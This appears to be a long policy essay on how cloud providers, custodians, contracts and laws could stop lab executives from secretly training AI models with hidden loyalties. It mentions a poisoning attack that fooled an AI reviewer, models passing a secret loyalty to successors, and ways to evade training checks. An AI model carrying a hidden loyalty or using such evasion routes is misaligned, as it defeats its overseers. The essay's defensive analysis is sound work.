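Poisoned data in an approved run would still get a valid signature. Human reviewers or filtering software might catch the data before training, but Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer that got past an AI reviewer even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. The signed history would then mainly help investigators afterward, by showing which dataset went into the model and who approved it.

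The check also depends on who controls it. If lab leaders hold the signing key, they can have someone sign a false record, and if they control the servers, they can order staff to turn the check off. They may not need to release the altered model publicly either, since it could pass on its loyalty by helping to train its successor inside the lab. To prevent that, the check would have to cover every machine that can load the model, including those that only lab staff use.

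## The SpaceX lease and Microsoft's 2025 cut-off: who can instruct a cloud provider

If a lab rents its servers, the cloud company could in principle keep a check running after the lab's executives order it turned off. The company would need a legal right to defy its customer and a reason to exercise that right. In the two closest cases, a provider claimed or used a power to withdraw computers on grounds of principle, but neither case involved a training rule.

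### Musk's condition on the Colossus lease

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had built to train Grok. xAI had by then become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The deal covered more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) presumed in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would decide what counted as harm. That would be uncomfortable for Anthropic, which Musk had called "evil" three months earlier.

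SpaceX may not have any such right. The condition was not in the press release and may not be in the contract (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). SpaceX's stock market filings don't settle the question, because the company left the agreements out of them. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked about the omission in May, SpaceX replied that the agreements were ordinary business and that it did not substantially depend on them. It said it could easily find other uses for the chips, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), quotes the exchange.

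### A 90-day exit

The right to end the lease on notice is much better documented. SpaceX disclosed on May 20 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either party could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX added in its June prospectus that neither side could give notice during the first three months.

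The two companies have since enlarged the deal and made it harder to cancel. Cape Fear Advisors, citing Anthropic's October filing, reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, cancelling again requires 90 days' notice.

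SpaceX can give notice without a reason, so it would not have to prove in court that Anthropic had done anything wrong. But the process is too slow to stop a training run. If SpaceX found evidence of a secret run in early December 2026, it could not use this right to end the first agreement until about April 2027, or the second until around the end of May. A small post-training run can finish in 80 minutes. Commercial contracts often allow a faster exit after a serious breach, and these may too, but the terms the companies have described publicly don't include one.

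Anthropic has the same right to leave the deal, and its executives could use it if they disliked SpaceX's questions. Losing Colossus would not necessarily stop the suspicious work, either. Anthropic used the new capacity to raise usage limits for its customers, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. It also rents chips from other companies, so a cut-off might inconvenience programmers who pay for Claude while a secret run continued elsewhere.

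### Who would judge a breach

Unlike a training-integrity rule, Musk's condition concerns what an AI does rather than how the lab made it. A model with a secret loyalty might behave well until its beneficiary needs it to do something else. By the time SpaceX saw harm, the lab could have been using the model for months, including to train its successors.

SpaceX would also have little evidence of its own beyond usage and power readings. To judge whether a model had harmed humanity, Musk would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers or the model's public behavior. He has not published a standard of proof or named an independent judge.

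Musk also has a commercial interest in the answer, because SpaceX trains Grok and competes with Anthropic. In late May, he said SpaceX might need the chips back if compute became "super tight", according to The Next Web. If SpaceX reclaimed them during a shortage and cited harm to humanity, outsiders would struggle to tell which was the real reason.

For now, SpaceX probably has more financial reason to ignore a problem than to invent one. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $5 billion. SpaceX did tell the SEC that it could easily replace Anthropic, but it said so while explaining why it didn't need to file the contracts, and at the time the agreed monthly fee was less than half what it is now.

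### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft went further by investigating a customer and withdrawing services. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. By July, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, according to the Guardian reporting summarized in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025).

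Microsoft had already reviewed its work in Israel after earlier criticism, and said in May that it believed it had kept its human rights commitments there. On August 15, nine days after the new report, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibited such use of Azure.

Microsoft acted on September 25, 41 days after it announced the review and 50 days after the article. Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had not accessed the customer's content at any point. The reviewers instead examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence of how much storage Israel's defense ministry was using in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's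 report. Microsoft therefore disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Microsoft's 2025 cut-off suggests that a provider could help enforce training rules. Microsoft acted against a government customer without opening the customer's files, and it could withdraw some services while leaving others running. A lab's provider might similarly freeze one cluster whose use is unexplained without taking down the lab's public products.

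However, Microsoft's records could show how much the ministry stored but apparently not what the recordings contained. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources included people outside the company with information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft closed the review in June 2026 without examining the data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*. The lead came from people who knew about the program. In a lab, such people would be whistleblowers, but a secret training run may need very few people, so there may be few who could report it.

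Unit 8200 also appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands before the cut-off, within days of the first article, according to the Guardian text reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. GeekWire reported that sources told The Guardian the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. According to Berger, Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data before the cut-off and lost no operational capability.

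A lab could move a model much more easily. The weights of the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example take up 200 gigabytes, less than a fifty-thousandth of the Israeli military's data. It would be hard to find enough chips elsewhere to continue a very large run, but not to find 32 chips for a small one.

Berger warns that if technology companies cut off security agencies more often, those agencies may eventually stop relying on private providers, especially foreign ones. AI labs could react the same way, by building their own data centers or choosing whichever provider scrutinizes its customers least.

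### Whose orders the provider follows

Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service against a customer, so it did not have to decide who inside the Israeli military spoke for that customer. A provider enforcing a lab's training rule would have to decide who speaks for the lab, because the person breaking the rule may be the one who normally gives the provider instructions.

Under US law, a supplier can generally rely on an officer who reasonably appears to have authority to act for a corporate customer, and a chief executive almost always appears to have it. If a chief executive ordered a new cluster without logging and a security engineer objected, the provider would have good legal reasons to obey the chief executive.

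A provider can't claim to have relied on a chief executive's apparent authority if it knew the company had limited that authority. A lab could therefore notify its provider in writing that no executive may, for example, turn off run logging or open an unlogged cluster without someone else's approval. The same executives could later withdraw the notice, so the arrangement also has to specify who can change it.

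A simpler approach is to write the training rule into the provider's terms. If the contract requires a log entry for every job, the provider can treat a missing entry as a breach, much as Microsoft did with mass surveillance. But the provider could also overlook the breach, or agree with the executives to delete the requirement.

### Naming the board or a trustee

The contract could instead require the provider to take certain instructions only from the lab's board of directors. The board can usually dismiss the chief executive, so it has authority over the person the rule is meant to constrain. But executives often sit on the board, and boards routinely delegate decisions to them.

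Anthropic's unusual structure shows why it matters who can instruct the cloud provider. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director, and its president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees it intends to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. Once the company sells shares to the public, an entity belonging to its seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

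A contract that required instructions from "the board" would therefore still give Anthropic's two most senior executives a say. Naming the trust, or only the directors it elects, would put the decision in more independent hands. The trust can choose directors but cannot give orders to SpaceX or any other provider unless the company separately grants it that power.

If the lab and the provider are the only parties to the contract, they can ordinarily change it by agreement. A provider that earns billions of dollars from a lab has little reason to refuse when the lab's executives ask it to remove a clause. The trustee should therefore sign too, and the contract should require all three signatures for any change.

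They could still move the work to another provider. To prevent this, the lab would have to promise the trustee to train only with providers that had accepted the same terms, and the promise would have to cover the lab's own data centers too. Someone could still rent 32 chips with a credit card, but that would breach the promise, and the trustee could take the breach to court.

### Rights for an outsider

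The parties could also give the outsider enforceable rights without making it a signatory. US contract law lets a third-party beneficiary sue if the parties intended the contract to give it rights, but not if it merely happens to benefit. Since many commercial contracts expressly exclude third-party rights, a lab and its provider would need to name the auditor or foundation and state what it can enforce.

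Making the auditor a beneficiary of the contract is weaker than making it a party. The lab and provider can generally change a beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary has relied on them, sued over them or accepted them at either party's request, unless the contract forbids such changes. Executives might therefore be able to remove the auditor's right before the auditor uses it. They could also take new work to a different provider whose contract gives the auditor no such right.

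Even a secure right to sue has limited value to an auditor who never learns of the breach. The contract would have to guarantee the auditor regular records, such as the provider's monthly statement of chip-hours. It should also entitle the auditor to a court order enforcing the rule, because the auditor might have no financial loss to compensate.

### An escrow-style agreement

In software escrow, a supplier gives a copy of its source code to a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business. A lab could similarly authorize an agent to instruct the lab's cloud provider if certain events occur.

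Banks offer a closer model. When a company borrows against its bank account, the company, the bank and the lender may sign a control agreement, in which the bank promises to follow the lender's instructions about the account without further consent from the company. In a common version, the company uses the account freely until the lender sends the bank a notice, after which the bank stops taking the company's instructions. The bank only has to recognize a valid notice and doesn't have to decide whether the company defaulted.

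For an AI lab, the arrangement might work as follows:

1. The lab, the provider and an outside custodian sign an agreement listing the events that allow the custodian to act, such as a missing run log or a large block of unexplained chip-hours.
2. The provider sends the custodian usage records every month, or more often.
3. If one of the listed events occurs, the custodian sends the provider a notice.
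4. The provider preserves its records and freezes the clusters named in the notice, leaving the lab's other services running.
5. The freeze ends when the custodian withdraws the notice or an arbitrator overrules it.

This would relieve the provider of judging the customer's conduct, a job that Musk apparently wants. The provider would probably want protection from lawsuits over the custodian's mistakes, as banks do under control agreements. The lab would reasonably want a fast appeal, since a mistaken freeze could waste a very expensive training run.

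The lab's executives could not amend the agreement without the custodian, but they could take work elsewhere. Lenders handle a similar risk by forbidding borrowers to keep money in other accounts and demanding repayment if they do. The custodian would need comparable leverage. A major investor or lender could make funding depend on the agreement, whereas a small charity with the same contractual rights might have to spend years in court enforcing them.

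### A court order

A court has more power than any private custodian. It can order a lab to stop a run or preserve evidence, and require a provider to hand over its records. In urgent cases, a US judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the lab. An order against the lab can also bind a provider that knows about the order and helps the lab violate it.

Executives can't amend a court order, and they would risk being held in contempt if they moved the forbidden work to another provider. But somebody has to sue first, and breaking an internal training rule is not in itself illegal, so the plaintiff would need another legal claim. A trustee might sue for breach of contract, or shareholders might argue that the company misled them about its controls.

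The person suing also needs enough evidence to persuade a judge. Court orders therefore work best alongside one of the contractual arrangements, which could supply both the legal claim and the records. Without such an arrangement, a court is more likely to help reconstruct what happened than to stop a short training run.

### What a US statute could require

A law could require every provider to report certain facts or to freeze a cluster when a regulator demands it. Executives could lobby against the law but not change it themselves. They might be able to avoid it by moving the work, depending on what the law covers. A law covering only companies that rent out chips would exclude a lab's own data centers, and one covering only domestic facilities might miss chips abroad.

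The US Constitution would also limit such a law. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Lu (2025) examined what the government could make providers do. Lu mainly distinguishes reporting how much compute a customer used, which is probably lawful, from inspecting the customer's data, which often may not be.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally restrict private companies, but courts may treat a company as the government's agent if the law compels it to search. Lu compares compute monitoring with the rules on child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online services to report such material when they discover it but does not require them to look for it, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. By the same reasoning, a law requiring providers to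 report violations they knew about would be safer from a Fourth Amendment challenge than one requiring them to inspect every training job.

Fourth Amendment protection also depends on the type of information. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a caller had no protected privacy interest in the numbers he dialed, because the phone company recorded them for business purposes. Lu concludes that records of compute purchases and usage would probably be unprotected for the same reason. But Lu argues that customers who encrypt their training data can reasonably expect privacy, and cites later Supreme Court decisions protecting cell phone contents and location records. Courts have not settled this for cloud data, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy.

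Automated monitoring would raise a further problem, because a regulator might need a warrant in some parts of the country to open data from a job that a provider's workload classifier had flagged but none of its employees had looked at. Federal appeals courts have split on similar cases involving flagged images, with two ruling against the government and two allowing the search.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including some corporate disclosures. It can more freely require businesses to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to report. Lu thinks reports of training time and compute would meet this standard. A requirement to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes might not, because the provider would be giving an opinion.

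A law about training rules could be safer if it required providers to answer simple factual questions, such as whether a job had a log entry. A provider that can see the log can answer that with a yes or no. It would probably have to inspect the training data even to guess whether the job was meant to give the model a secret loyalty.

Lu also argues that forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. The FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock a shooter's iPhone raised the same issue, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved it. Lu's argument here seems weaker than the one about usage records, because Lu treats encryption code as a statement of the company's values, while other scholars say that purely functional code is not protected speech.

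### Privacy promises and consent

Providers have also made promises to customers. According to Lu, Amazon promises not to access or use customer content without consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. All three let customers use encryption and confidential computing to prevent the provider from reading their data.

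These promises protect the lab, so the lab can waive them. It could agree that a provider will send chip-hour records to a named auditor. The Fourth Amendment would not normally apply if that auditor is private and independent of the government. Courts disagree about whether accepting a company's general terms counts as consent to a government search, partly because many people never read them. A negotiated contract listing the exact records and recipients would be much clearer evidence of consent.

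The lab's executives would probably sign that consent. Unless the contract made it irrevocable, they could try to withdraw it just when the auditor needed the records. A trustee's signature would also help here.

### The rules in late 2026

No general customer-identification rule for US cloud providers appears to be in force. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024, and it was still a proposal when Lu described it in autumn 2025. The proposal drew on executive orders from both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, so it kept some legal basis after the Biden order was rescinded. As drafted, though, it would exempt most leading American labs.

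November's export-control rule targets foreign access to chips and does not require a provider to cut off an American lab that breaks its own rules. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act mainly impose duties on AI developers.

California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The final version would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources promptly. Even this bill would not have required a provider to act when a lab's leaders broke an internal rule, so a provider that wanted to act today would have to rely mainly on its contract.

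## Anthropic's 2026 compute contracts and labs that control their own data centers

A contract with a cloud provider can restrain a lab's executives only on machines that the provider runs. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, 2026 and amended in November, describes in unusual detail where the company gets its compute. Anthropic still rents heavily from cloud companies, but it is also moving into data centers where the outsiders on site work for Anthropic. Some of its competitors already run their own data centers.

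### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By November 10, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that falls before the end of 2030.

Most of the commitments are hard to cancel. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the version of November 2, when the total was $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that came with termination rights or depended on conditions such as a supplier finding financing, while the other 76% did not.

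The largest cloud contracts are below. The terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | If Anthropic uses less or wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Pays the shortfall; can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
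| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Can cancel only if Microsoft breaches, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Can give 90 days' notice after an initial period |

The guaranteed minimums could make a provider more willing to enforce a training rule. If Anthropic disliked Amazon's questions and moved its work elsewhere, it would still owe Amazon the $110 billion. Amazon would risk losing only the spending above the minimum and any future contract.

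But if Amazon froze a cluster without a contractual right to do so, Anthropic could call the freeze a serious breach and try to cancel the contract. An agreement on training rules would therefore need to state that a freeze ordered by the outside custodian is not a breach.

### Suppliers that invest in their customer

Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and resell its models through their clouds, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three companies also use Anthropic's models and compete with it.

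Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Adding it Up* that Amazon values its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. If news of a secret training run reduced that value by 1%, Amazon would lose about $2.4 billion on paper, which gives it a reason to settle the matter quietly.

The investments don't give these companies much formal power over Anthropic's executives. Strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting stock, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Cape Fear Advisors reports ownership caps of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Amazon can't vote out a director who tolerates violations of a training rule, so its cloud contract may give it more influence than its shares do.

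Competition creates the opposite incentive, since a provider that is also a rival might be glad to report Anthropic or to exaggerate what it found. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could learn about its compute needs and use that information in their own strategies. Anthropic would have good reason to refuse if Google asked to read its training log. Each provider could instead send its usage records to an independent custodian, who would compare them with the log without showing the log to any provider.

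### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic wants to depend less on these companies. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first of these data centers opened in 2026. It also reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and had signed $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun.

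Anthropic expects this approach to account for a growing share of its compute. As of June, it had reportedly signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US data centers, according to Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. It has also discussed leasing up to a gigawatt of capacity directly from a developer, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*.

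Several companies share the work at such a site. In Lockwood's outline of Anthropic's partnership with the operator Fluidstack, firms such as Hut 8 and TeraWulf may supply the land and power. Fluidstack leases the site and appears to install and run the chips, networks and storage, though Lockwood adds a question mark to that role. Anthropic runs its jobs on this hardware. Google has agreed to cover Fluidstack's lease payments if Fluidstack can't.

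Lockwood is unsure who administers the machines, and this matters most for enforcement. The administrator can install the machines' basic software, decide who may log in, read their activity and cut them off. If Fluidstack is the administrator, it could keep records much as a cloud provider does. But it would be running the site for Anthropic alone, so it would have little reason to question an order from Anthropic's chief executive. If Anthropic administers the machines, Fluidstack may see little more than the hardware.

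Direct leasing could also remove the need for the billing records that make a cloud provider a useful source of evidence. A company that leases out chips for five years at a fixed rent receives the same payment whether the chips train a model or sit idle, so it has no commercial reason to measure their use. An auditor who wanted usage data would need the lease to require metering.

### Who runs the other labs' machines

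Google's AI lab, DeepMind, trains on chips that Google designs, owns and operates. DeepMind's leaders don't command all of Google's data center staff, so those employees could provide some check on them, but not much of one on Google's chief executive, who is in charge of both groups.

SpaceX is in a similar position with xAI, but it is also an outside provider to Anthropic. In a May stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while selling Anthropic capacity across Colossus and Colossus II. Anthropic could ask SpaceX to send an auditor independent records of Anthropic's use. SpaceX could produce the same kind of records for Grok, but they would not be independent because Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and xAI.

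Meta operates its own large data centers, even those it doesn't fully own. Under a 2025 deal, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took an 80% stake in Hyperion, Meta's huge site in Louisiana. Meta leases the site back and manages the property. Labs may also lease data centers from one another. Meta and Anthropic were discussing a $10 billion lease in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026).

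OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center program, in January 2025 but has relied heavily on leasing. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the facility, and Oracle supplies and runs the chips that OpenAI rents.

| Lab and site | Owns the chips | Runs the building | Administers the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Google's sites | Google | Google | Google |
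| Meta, its own sites | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| xAI, Colossus II | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| OpenAI, Abilene | Oracle | Crusoe | Oracle |
| Anthropic, Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| Anthropic Direct | Leasing companies | Contractors such as Fluidstack | Fluidstack or Anthropic |

Who owns a data center is a poor guide to who could enforce a rule about the training done there. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investment groups Macquarie and GIC will fund and own new US data centers and rent them to Anthropic. They won't learn what the chips are training just by owning the buildings. Anthropic could have more control there than it has on Amazon's cloud, even if it owned neither the buildings nor the chips.

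The administrator must also be independent of the lab's leaders. Google administers the machines for DeepMind and for some of Anthropic's work. Google's chief executive has authority over the staff who do this, but Anthropic's executives do not.

### What each outsider could still do

A cloud operator has the most options, since it can measure use, preserve records and freeze a single cluster.

A facility manager who looks after only the building sees less, but still knows which racks are installed and how much power each one draws. Suppose an executive secretly uses 32 chips for 80 minutes, as in the earlier example of a small post-training run. With servers and cooling, each chip might draw about 1.4 kilowatts, or about 45 kilowatts in total. That would stand out on a rack the lab had listed as idle, but probably not on one already doing approved work.

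The manager could also let an auditor install power sensors and inspect the equipment, or switch off a rack if the contract allowed it. But the lab hires the manager and could order the sensors removed unless the auditor had a separate right to keep them there.

Chip suppliers know how many chips they delivered but normally don't know how customers use them. Unless they build enforcement into the hardware, their main powers are to withhold new chips, repairs and software updates. A company that leases chips can also repossess them if the customer breaks the lease. These measures could take weeks or months, too long to stop an 80-minute run, but an executive might still worry about losing the next shipment.

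Suppliers who also provide money have more leverage. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent through notes worth up to $42 billion, and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. In principle, Google could also make funding depend on a clean report from an independent auditor of training records. Google would have to want this, and it is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

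A power supplier knows the least about what a lab is running. At a one-gigawatt site, the 45-kilowatt run would account for about 0.0045% of the electricity, far less than the ordinary variation in demand. Cutting the supply would stop every job at the site, including legitimate ones. The supplier would also turn away a very valuable customer, since Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's dedicated power and data center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years.

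If a lab owns and runs its own data centers, its chip and power suppliers may be the only other companies with physical leverage over it. Neither can supervise small training runs. To do that, an outsider would need equipment or staff inside the data center and a legal right to keep them there.

### Using several providers as witnesses

A lab that rents from several companies gives an auditor several independent sources of records. These records help most when an executive would need more than one provider's cooperation to keep a secret. For example, a lab might train a model on Google's machines and serve it to customers from Amazon's. Google's machines could issue a signed training record, and Amazon's could load the weights only if they came with that record. An executive who trained an altered model would then have to defeat the checks at both companies, or use the model only inside the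 lab.

Extra providers make it easier to hide a training run if one dishonest or careless provider is enough. If a lab has five providers, each with an independent 10% chance of agreeing to conceal a run, the chance that at least one agrees is about 41%.

- Chance that all five agree: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%
- Chance that at least one agrees: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The 10% is hypothetical, but the gap shows why adding providers can strengthen or weaken a control. If the control compares each company's chip-hours with the lab's log, the executive needs only one of the five companies to lie, the one whose machines did the secret training.

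### Work that moves between providers

Anthropic has built software that decides which jobs run on which chips across its providers. Anthropic calls it a "proprietary orchestration layer", and it covers Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from NVIDIA and AMD. According to Forlini, the software took years of investment and helps Anthropic depend less on any one supplier.

For the same reason, it could weaken a freeze. If Google stopped a suspicious job, Anthropic might restart it at Amazon or in one of its own leased facilities. Moving between types of chip may require code changes, but a lab with this software has already done much of that work. Customers might not notice, either. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers,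 and most went to research and development.

A freeze would therefore have to apply to the job wherever it runs. The custodian could send the same notice to every provider, identifying the weights, data and code by their hashes. But providers that can't see inside a job can't check those hashes, so the machines would have to check them automatically. An executive could evade that check by making a trivial edit to a file, which would change its hash. Allowing only jobs with valid approval would work better than blocking one forbidden job everywhere.

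The orchestration software already assigns jobs across providers, so it could help with that by sending the custodian a copy of each assignment before the job starts. If a provider then reported busy machines with no matching assignment, the custodian would know that someone had bypassed the software. Anthropic's staff control the software and could change what it sends, so the custodian would still need the provider's separate records, which may not exist at an Anthropic Direct site.

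### Finding every provider

The custodian also needs a complete list of providers, which is hard to compile from public documents. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with 2026 filings by its suppliers, investors and hosts. It found 18 relationships, but both parties named each other in only four. Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai, although Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it. Neither CoreWeave's filings nor Anthropic's mentioned their relationship, which appeared only in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor presentation. Companies don't have to name every supplier to investors, so these omissions don't suggest wrongdoing.

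The list of providers can also change quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. A custodian who updated the list once a year could miss a provider that a lab started and stopped using between updates.

Payment records would give a better list. The custodian could ask the lab's financial auditor for every company the lab paid for chips, cloud services, data center space or power, and then check that each site was sending usage records. For a lab that runs its own data centers, equipment purchases and electricity bills could reveal sites missing from the list. This would probably catch a secret data center, but not an executive who rents 32 chips for an afternoon with their own money.

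## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and collusion between lab and provider leaders

A complete list of providers helps a custodian only if those providers report honestly. A provider that reports a lab risks losing a customer, as does an auditor who reports the company that hired them. Economists measured how badly this conflict of interest distorted auditors' reports in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested a way to fix it.

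### A trial at 473 factories

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Under the original scheme, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

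Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, but plants reported paying about $480, and people in the business said $200 to $300 could buy a report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors were often skipping measurements. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system.

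At the other plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them about $900 per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

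Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% were over the limit in the repeat readings. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

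Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than finding more honest auditors.

In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because an accurate report mattered most to plants that expected a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but over 70% of the time when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

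The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't assigned at random. They also warn that the effect might fade if the people doing the repeat checks began colluding with the auditors.

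Gujarat adopted much of the reform in 2015, and software now assigns auditors at random across the state. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also select auditors at random, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, which gives polluters more reason to win over the official.

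### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Better-paid and more prestigious auditors can fail in the same way. In 2000, Enron, the American energy company that collapsed the next year, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to a U.S. Senate report on Enron's board. Andersen had helped design some of the transactions it audited.

In February 2001, Andersen discussed its concerns about Enron and decided to keep the client. Fox News (2015) reported that Andersen estimated the fees could reach $100 million a year and thought it could manage the risks. The next month, it removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing Enron's accounts at Enron's request. Enron's directors told Senate staff that they had regularly given Andersen a chance to speak without management present, and that it had never raised its concerns.

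Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later denied that money had influenced the audit, saying that Enron supplied "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees" at a $10 billion firm, according to CFO. But Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, so it had risked the whole firm for that fraction. Andersen may have taken that risk because the partners on the account had different interests from the firm, since losing Enron could have ended a partner's career even though it would have barely affected Andersen's revenue.

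### From factories to data centers

SpaceX depends on Anthropic for about a third of its revenue, a far larger share than Andersen ever got from Enron. The Gujarat reform can't simply be copied to weaken that dependence, because nobody can assign a lab a new cloud provider at random every year. A custodian could instead assign the auditor who compares the provider's records with the lab's training log. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends that auditors examine how a company uses its chips, and notes that a company's failure to account for its compute could be a sign that it is trying to mislead them.

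Training runs are also harder to check a second time. An inspector in Gujarat could return ten days later and sample the same chimney, but a secret training run may last 80 minutes and leave nothing to sample. The second reading has to come from separate equipment that was already running at the time, such as a power sensor that neither the lab nor the provider controls.

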